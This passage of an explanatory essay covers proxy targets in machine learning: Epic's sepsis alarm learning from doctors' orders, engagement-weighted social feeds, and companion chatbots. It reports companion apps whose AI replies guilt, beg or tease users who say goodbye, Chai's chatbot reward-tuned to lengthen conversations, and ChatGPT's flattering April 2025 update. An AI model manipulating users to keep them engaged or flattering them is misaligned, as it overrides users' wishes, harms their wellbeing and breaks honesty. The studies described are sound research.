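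3. At 11:15 the model updates the score. In the training data, antibiotic orders often went with sepsis, so the score jumps past the threshold.
4. At 12:00 the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis.
5. A researcher who tests the model takes the highest score before 12:00 and counts a correct prediction, 45 minutes ahead of onset.

The doctor was 15 minutes ahead of the alarm, but the test result gives no hint of that.

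A model could score very well this way. Suppose it ignored the patient's condition altogether and gave a high score to everyone with a blood culture order and a low score to everyone else. If doctors order cultures for 80 per cent of patients who later meet the criteria and for 10 per cent of other patients (again invented figures), the AUROC is

0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

The first product is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has an order and a random patient without sepsis does not. The bracket covers ties, which count as half. Before doctors place any orders, all patients have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

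### What happened when researchers moved the cut-off earlier

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and counted only scores from before onset. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. An alert had a 12 per cent chance of being right, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis.

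That study counted the model's scores up to the point when patients met the criteria for sepsis, by which time many doctors had already acted. Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, used an earlier cut-off. They analysed 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9 per cent involved sepsis, and gave each stay the model's highest score before the cut-off. They treated four kinds of order as signs that staff suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and measurements of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very ill patients.

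| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a patient with an alert was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient. This row also covers the usual situation, because in 84.8 per cent of sepsis cases staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

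When Kamran and colleagues applied a cut-off for one kind of order at a time, blood cultures made the most difference. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before a culture was ordered, but only to 0.61 when they counted those made before fluids were ordered. Doctors often order cultures because they strongly suspect sepsis. Fluid orders tended to come after patients had met the sepsis criteria, so that cut-off excluded little data.

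The drop to 0.47 has two possible causes, which the study could only partly separate. The model may have relied on doctors' orders, or it may simply have had less data, since the median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record by the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time they met the criteria. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so early prediction is hard for any model with these data. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which fits the idea that it had relied on doctors' orders.

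### Epic's replies

Epic objected that the 2021 study used a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It told Jercich that a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold also misses more cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on any one threshold. Michigan's hospital committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for its own alerts, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

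Epic's other argument was stronger. In the same data, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and Epic said staff might otherwise have missed them. But to reach these patients, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each patient.

After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson said that hospitals using the model had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and seen 44 per cent lower odds of dying from sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The mortality figure comes from a comparison of patients before and after one alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues consider this comparison prone to bias because it identified sepsis patients through billing codes and because staff who are watching for sepsis also record more mild cases, which makes the death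 rate look better. The evidence on antibiotics conflicts, as Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in timing. An alarm that follows a doctor's suspicion could still speed up treatment by alerting a nurse or pharmacist, but it would not find patients everyone had overlooked.

Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." The choice between those definitions depends on the alarm's purpose. If onset means when a clinician acted, no test can show whether the alarm would have helped that clinician act sooner.

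### A second version with a new label

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus, and said that no single definition is universally accepted. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

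*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC before onset | AUROC before staff acted | Threshold to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case found within 12 hours |
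|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The old model, running on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's performance also dropped little when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site, a large improvement in the area where the first version had failed.

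The alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to help identify Sepsis-3 in the records. An alert can therefore make it more likely that the patient is labeled septic and the alert is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this effect was large, because the rate of sepsis did not change at any site and all four had already used alerts from the old model.

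Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new model at the Mass General Brigham health system without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. Discarding scores that came after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUROC, but discarding those that came after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. This could mean that the new model still relies partly on doctors' suspicions. However, precision (the share of flagged patients who have sepsis), averaged over thresholds, rose when the AUROC fell, so discarding the later scores may also have changed the mix of patients in the comparison.

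They also checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Of the encounters, 5,832 met Sepsis-3, 3,881 met the CDC's surveillance definition, and 2,366 met a version of the Medicare definition used to judge hospitals' quality. The AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. A buyer could therefore see three quite different accuracy figures for the same model and patients.

### Patients whom nobody treated

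After the change to Sepsis-3, the label still depended on staff behaviour. To apply the definition to hundreds of thousands of records, Wong and colleagues needed a sign of infection that a computer could find. They counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics close to that time. To be labelled as sepsis, a case also had to show the patient's organ function worsening by a set amount around the same time.

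Suppose a patient has sepsis, but the staff attribute the symptoms to heart failure. Nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, and the patient dies. The records then show a death without sepsis. Researchers would count an alert for this patient as a false alarm and the absence of an alert as correct. Training on the same record would teach the model to give similar patients a low score.

These patients most need an alarm, but no accuracy figure based on this label can show how many of them the model finds. Their number is hard to estimate. Kamran and colleagues also used criteria based on vital signs and organ function, and in their data 6 per cent of the stays with sepsis had none of the four orders. Some of those patients may not have had sepsis. Doctors could settle individual cases by reading the full records, the standard researchers use to judge automated labels, but this is slow for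 a large sample.

The label can also date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

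An alarm can therefore go off before the labeled onset of sepsis and still be late. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset at one balanced threshold. If those patients resembled the ones in the survey, a typical warning would have come 3.6 hours after clinicians would have wanted to start treatment.

Doctors on a real ward may be slower than doctors reading a short case description. In Kamran and colleagues' data, which used a different definition, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before onset, though in a quarter of cases it came more than 11 hours before. All eight cases in the survey were sepsis, so it does not show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated needlessly. A label set at the time an expert would have started treatment would be closer to what patients need, but somebody would have to collect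 those judgements for patients with and without sepsis.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces 192 scores for a patient who stays two days. Most studies reduce these to one number per patient, usually the highest, but nurses and doctors have to deal with each alert.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting by patient with counting by prediction. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently, without retraining it, during 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction. At a threshold of 25, there were 6 false alerts for each true one by patient and 24 by prediction.

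The count by patient used each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. If a patient had false alarms on the first three days and developed sepsis on the fifth, a high score just before onset would make that patient count as a success, and the false alarms would not be counted. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

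In the count by prediction, each hour's score was counted as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours. The result, 0.62, is unusually low compared with the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found by prediction with a 12-hour limit and the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found with an 8-hour limit. Both studies used retrained models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so the easy pattern that most sepsis appears soon after arrival did not raise the model's result. The studies agree more closely on workload, as Wong and colleagues found 21 to 35 alerts for each case found within 12 hours, which is close to the Boston figure.

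Hospitals can reduce alerts by muting a patient's alarm for some hours after it goes off, but this doesn't make the model more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC by prediction dropped to 0.53. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and each one muted later alerts that might have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside, or using the score to put patients on a watch list. Over a whole stay, it takes only four to eight alerts to find one case, so a watch list suits the model better than an urgent call.

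The choice of patients in a test matters as much as the counting method. About two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of those patients are fairly easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

### Testing an alarm where it will be used

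Health systems often switch on such tools without testing them on their own patients. Wong and colleagues' study of four sites shows the risk. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used MetroHealth's setting.

The new model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count, a routine test, is ready. At Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before they had a usable score, and the study excluded them. A threshold that catches 60 per cent of the remaining patients therefore catches only about 42 per cent of all cases. At Emory, where the study excluded about 10 per cent, the same calculation gives 54 per cent.

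The first version had already done worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which describes a study of nine hospitals. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, so the alarm may be least dependable in the hospitals that see the most sepsis.

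A silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham lets a hospital find such problems before they affect patients. Staff there trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters and then recorded its scores for almost six months. A threshold of 9 would catch 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases but flag 21 per cent of all encounters, and only 11 per cent of those alerts would be correct. No threshold made an alert more likely to be right than wrong. A hospital with these results can decide who should receive the alerts, or whether to use them.

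The alarm needs to be tested more than once because patients change. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that alerts from the first version jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Later tests are harder to interpret because using the alarm changes the orders that go into the label.

### TREWS, an alarm designed with clinicians

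Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another alarm, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which the company Bayesian Health sells. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) contrasts it with the first version of Epic's alarm. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped design TREWS from the start, and the developers built it around how these clinicians work. A prospective study at several hospitals linked it to fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter periods of organ failure and earlier antibiotics.

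The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the product on 30 April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). This type of clearance means the FDA found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company calls its product the first AI-based device with FDA clearance to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The clearance text reproduced by Innolitics (2026) allows the alarm to be used only as an aid, not as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis.

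TREWS has better evidence of benefit to patients than either Epic model, but the reason is not clear. Its accuracy is similar to that of Epic's second version, although the studies counted differently. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, reports an AUROC of 0.88 for TREWS in prospective use, down from 0.97 in internal tests. About 27 per cent of its alerts were right, and the review lists false alarms as a main limitation. No study has yet measured the effect of Epic's second version on deaths.

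Mirugwe believes that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason for the better results, but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis, the hospitals that used them and the support those hospitals gave. Hospitals that involve their nurses in designing an alarm may also be better at treating sepsis generally. To isolate the effect of the design process, researchers would have to randomly assign similar hospitals to an alarm built with clinicians or one built without them, with both alarms trained on the same data and the same label.

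## Feeds and companion chatbots tuned for engagement

Social media feeds and companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, learn from what their users do, whereas the sepsis alarm learned from what doctors did. Clicks and replies are easy to record, arrive within seconds and tend to bring in money, so a company can have a financial reason to keep optimizing for them even when they are a poor measure of what users need.

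### How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

When someone opens an app, the platform has far more posts than it can show. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this person will take each of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

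In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of user action, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). *Bonsai* (2025) describes how Reddit, once known for a fairly simple "Hot" feed, also moved to personalised engagement ranking.

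The models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a share has a weight of 3, and the platform has two posts to rank (all figures are invented).

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
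| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Raising the reply weight from 2 to 5 moves the insult to the top. The two posts tie at 0.29 when the weight is 3, and the insult ranks first at any higher weight. The users and the predictions are the same in both columns. To set the weight, the platform has to judge what a reply is worth, which it can't determine from its logs.

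The logs also reflect the platform's earlier rankings, because people mostly engage with whatever the feed puts in front of them. A model trained on the logs therefore learns partly from those rankings. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people looked at versions of Reddit's popular feed in which researchers had moved posts up or down. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40 per cent, but did not change how people judged its quality. Few participants thought that position had influenced them.

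### Facebook's "meaningful interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would stop measuring success by time spent on the site and look instead at engagement such as comments, according to Axios' *Media Trends* (2018). Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the new ranking would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site at first, and they did, according to Fortune (2018). He also told investors that people would put up with advertisements around things they cared about, so the company expected to gain in the long run.

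Meaningful contact with friends is a plausible need. The trouble was in the proxy, because a quarrel produces comments too.

Facebook had already made a similar choice about emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, based on internal documents, that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted a reaction such as "love", "haha" or "angry" as worth five likes. One employee warned that this could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

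A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends Facebook's emoji weights. People chose the other emojis less often than the default like, so each one was a stronger sign of interest. "Love" was also 25 to 30 times as common as "angry", so it had far more influence on the feed overall. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

Which posts gained matters more than the totals. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the other political side drew especially many comments and angry reactions. "Angry" was the most popular reaction in their data, which suggests that political posts attract a different mix of reactions from the site as a whole. They conclude that the 2018 change may have helped hostile posts. Their study compared posts with one another, not the feed before and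 after the change, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect was.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues examined a live ranking more directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter's algorithm had ranked for that person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. A browser extension covered the page during collection so that nobody saw the tweets early. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

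People choose whom to follow, so a feed might be angry only because the people they follow are angry. Comparing it with the chronological set largely controls for that. The study reports differences between the two sets in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47 SD, rising to 0.75 SD among political tweets) and more hostility towards a political out-group (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt angrier (0.27 SD) and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17 SD), although they also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD).

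For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall they liked the algorithm's choices a little better (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (0.18 SD). In Twitter's A/B tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site, but for politics, at least, the extra time did not come from showing people tweets they said they wanted.

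The researchers built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the algorithm's, and more happiness. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from political opponents became rarer. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead, they removed much of the hostility without narrowing the feed in this way.

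A pool of twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to arrange news posts themselves. Their feeds differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did, but contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide. Many interviewees said they wanted to see other views. Since 30 per cent of the interviewees were political independents, the result may not apply to committed partisans.

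### Experiments that re-ranked live feeds

A survey that asks people about individual tweets can't show whether a feed has a lasting effect on them. Several teams have since altered the feeds people use, mostly to study "affective polarisation", or dislike of people in the other party. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in Science in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. For some participants, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features far down the feed. Others saw more of these posts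 than usual. After a week, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group did, and the second felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group. Most participants noticed no effect on their feed.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 American election. For example, the alternatives promoted constructive posts, inserted reliable news or added posts that defied political stereotypes.

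In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic one or the chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

| Experiment | Use of the site | Dislike of the other party | Mood and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer | Less anger while browsing, no difference afterwards |
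| Stray and colleagues: five alternatives, pooled | Down 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, up 0.32 on X | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | No effect on well-being |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | Up 0.14 SD | No effect | No effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | No significant change | No effect | No effect |

The effects on polarisation are small, though 1.5 degrees is about as much as the gap between the parties has widened in two and a half years. The effects on use are also small. People on X spent more time on the site with the alternative rankings, so X's own ranking was apparently not the best one for keeping them there. Platforms may therefore have room to reduce hostility without losing much engagement.

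Across the five alternative rankings, users' reports of good experiences fell slightly, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the rankings that inserted news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD with no significant drop in reported good experiences.

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, but switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts in the chronological feed. This may help explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. It also means that the algorithm had already partly shaped the chronological feed in the Twitter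 audit.

None of these experiments could change what other people post. If a platform re-ranked everyone's feed, people who want attention would have reason to change what they post, so the full effect might be larger. The extensions also worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones.

### Why more use can mean less welfare

Advertising income is one explanation for the gap between engagement and need, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a gap can arise without it. They model a platform whose operators want users to be happy but can observe only what users do. They compare these operators to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

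In the model, each user has a considered self and an impulsive self, and looks at one item after another.

1. An item is worth v on average to the considered self, which could have spent the time on something worth W.
2. After each item, the considered self remains interested with probability q. Its interest therefore lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average.
3. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".
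4. Once the considered self has had enough, the user leaves at the first item that fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing.

The expected length of a visit and its expected value to the considered self are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

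welfare = v/(1 − q) − W × length

If v and q are fixed, each item that moreishness adds to the visit lowers welfare by W. For example, with invented values of W = 1 and v = 1.6, each added item lowers welfare by 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
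| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

A visit of eight items can give the user a benefit of either zero or 4.8, and the platform records the same session length in both cases. If the platform raises p step by step, visits lengthen from five items to eight, and then use collapses as people go "cold turkey". Session length rises with p for as long as the user is willing to come, so the value of p that maximises it leaves the user with no benefit.

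Moreish content is not always bad, because it may also be more valuable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. Use and welfare grow together at first, and welfare peaks at 4 when visits last six items. But use is greatest at about 11.5 items, where welfare has fallen back to zero. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self's wishes are the person's real ones. They also assume that users are good at forecasting what a visit will do for them, so nobody in the model is worse off on average than if they had stayed away. Explaining compulsive use that leaves people worse off would require something the model omits, such as a habit that changes what people want later.

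### A chatbot trained to keep people talking

A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot writes its own text, so its developer can tune every sentence to keep people using it. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, described how it did this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023).

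The company took millions of past replies from its chatbots and labelled each one by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. A small model learned to predict this label, and its predictions served as the reward signal. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score.

The researchers also tried a label based on the app's "retry" button, which people press when they want a different reply. In a thirty-day A/B test, they compared three versions with a chatbot that had no reward model.

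| Label the model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users retried | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User writes back | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the two-selves model predicts this pattern if some of the extra conversation came from replies that hooked people without satisfying them. Conversation length also depended on factors unrelated to the content of the replies. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

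Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk to a chatbot for longer and come back to it are enjoying themselves. Returning is probably better evidence of enjoyment than writing one more message, but people who can't stop using a chatbot also return every day. The experiment did not measure whether users became less lonely, slept worse or saw their friends less. Star ratings added little. Users gave 84 per cent of rated replies the full four stars, and a model trained to predict four-star replies barely changed conversation length.

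### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

If a developer wants longer conversations, an obvious time to intervene is when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companions in six apps responded to a goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it tried to make the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

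Researchers found manipulation in 59 per cent of answers from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. The average across the five apps was 37.4 per cent. They found none in answers from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation.

De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app. Chai, the company known to have trained its chatbots to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of clinging replies among the five commercial apps. Some of these replies may have come from characters written to be dramatic, or from the fiction and dialogue used to train language models. The audit's results can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a company that tests only for time spent would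 have little reason to remove such replies.

The next experiment measured their effect on 1,161 American adults. After chatting with the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes, each participant sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

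| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but differences in enjoyment did not. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" answer produced much more curiosity than a neutral one, but the same enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three quarters of the users had said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. A dashboard that counts messages would show all of this as higher engagement.

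The last column of the table suggests that market pressure might correct only part of the problem. Begging and grabbing put people off, so a company that tracks how many users quit might drop those tactics. The "one more thing" answer kept people longest without raising their intention to quit, so a company that tests retention would probably miss it too.

A minute or two of unwanted chat is a small harm, and the value of companionship might far outweigh it. The evidence on companion chatbots' wider effects is mixed. Chen and Hiniker (2026) followed 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with chatbots in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*. The participants reported feeling better, having fewer symptoms of mental illness and learning social skills. They also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and had become less interested in dating people.

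Larger studies are less encouraging. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking chatbots put people in a slightly better mood during conversations, but this advantage shrank with repeated use, and after a month there was no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study that followed users over time, links sustained use to lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. But people who are already losing touch with friends may also turn to chatbots, so the link doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline.

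### Does behaviour show what people want?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. A good argument for it is that people spend time or money on their choices, whereas they can give a survey answer with little effort and may give one that makes them look good. Somebody who asks for serious news and then watches football may prefer football. A platform that overrides such choices for the user's own good is paternalistic, and may be wrong about what is good for the user.

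Some of the evidence supports this view. The Twitter users in the audit liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall. Three quarters of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already been using the algorithmic feed, even though they could switch to the chronological one, but this is weaker evidence because the algorithmic feed is the default. The researchers' "prosocial" feeds slightly worsened people's experience. Surveys are biased too. A feed built from users' stated wishes removed attacks on their friends but kept attacks on their opponents.

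Other results conflict with the idea that how much people use a product shows how much it benefits them. An item's position in a feed affects whether people click on it but not what they think of it. When a chatbot hints at unfinished business, people keep chatting but don't enjoy it more. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people stayed off social media and did not become less happy, while some became happier. If all the time people spent there were worth it to them, staying off should have made them less happy.

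Whether these designs are paternalistic depends largely on who sets the goal. The designers of the prosocial feeds chose to reduce polarisation, which mainly benefits society, while users bore the small downside. That choice needs a justification beyond the users' own preferences. Ranking tweets by a person's own answers imposes much less on that person. In the goodbye experiment, users had already said they wanted to leave, so a chatbot that lets them go doesn't override their wishes.

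Behaviour, as well as surveys, can show what users want on reflection, but developers have to choose to measure the behaviour that shows it. In Chai's test, pressing "retry" was a better predictor of whether users would return than writing back was.

Letting people adjust their own feeds avoids some of the paternalism, but few people look for the controls. In a test of short-video feeds described in *Compass* (2026), participants with manual controls used them fewer than twice on average, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well. Other participants, whose feed suggested preferences for them to accept or reject as they watched, felt significantly more in control and rejected fewer suggestions as the sessions went on. This suggests that people probably made little use of the manual controls partly because they had to leave the feed to find them, and not simply because they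 were content.

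## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and training on users' ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update gave more influence to users' ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. These ratings seem closer to users' needs than the measure Chai's developers used, which was what users did after a reply. Pressing a button is at least a deliberate judgement, whereas people may go on chatting out of politeness.

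OpenAI published two explanations of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, was a short apology. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, gave details of how the company trains, tests and approves such updates.

### How several reward signals make one score

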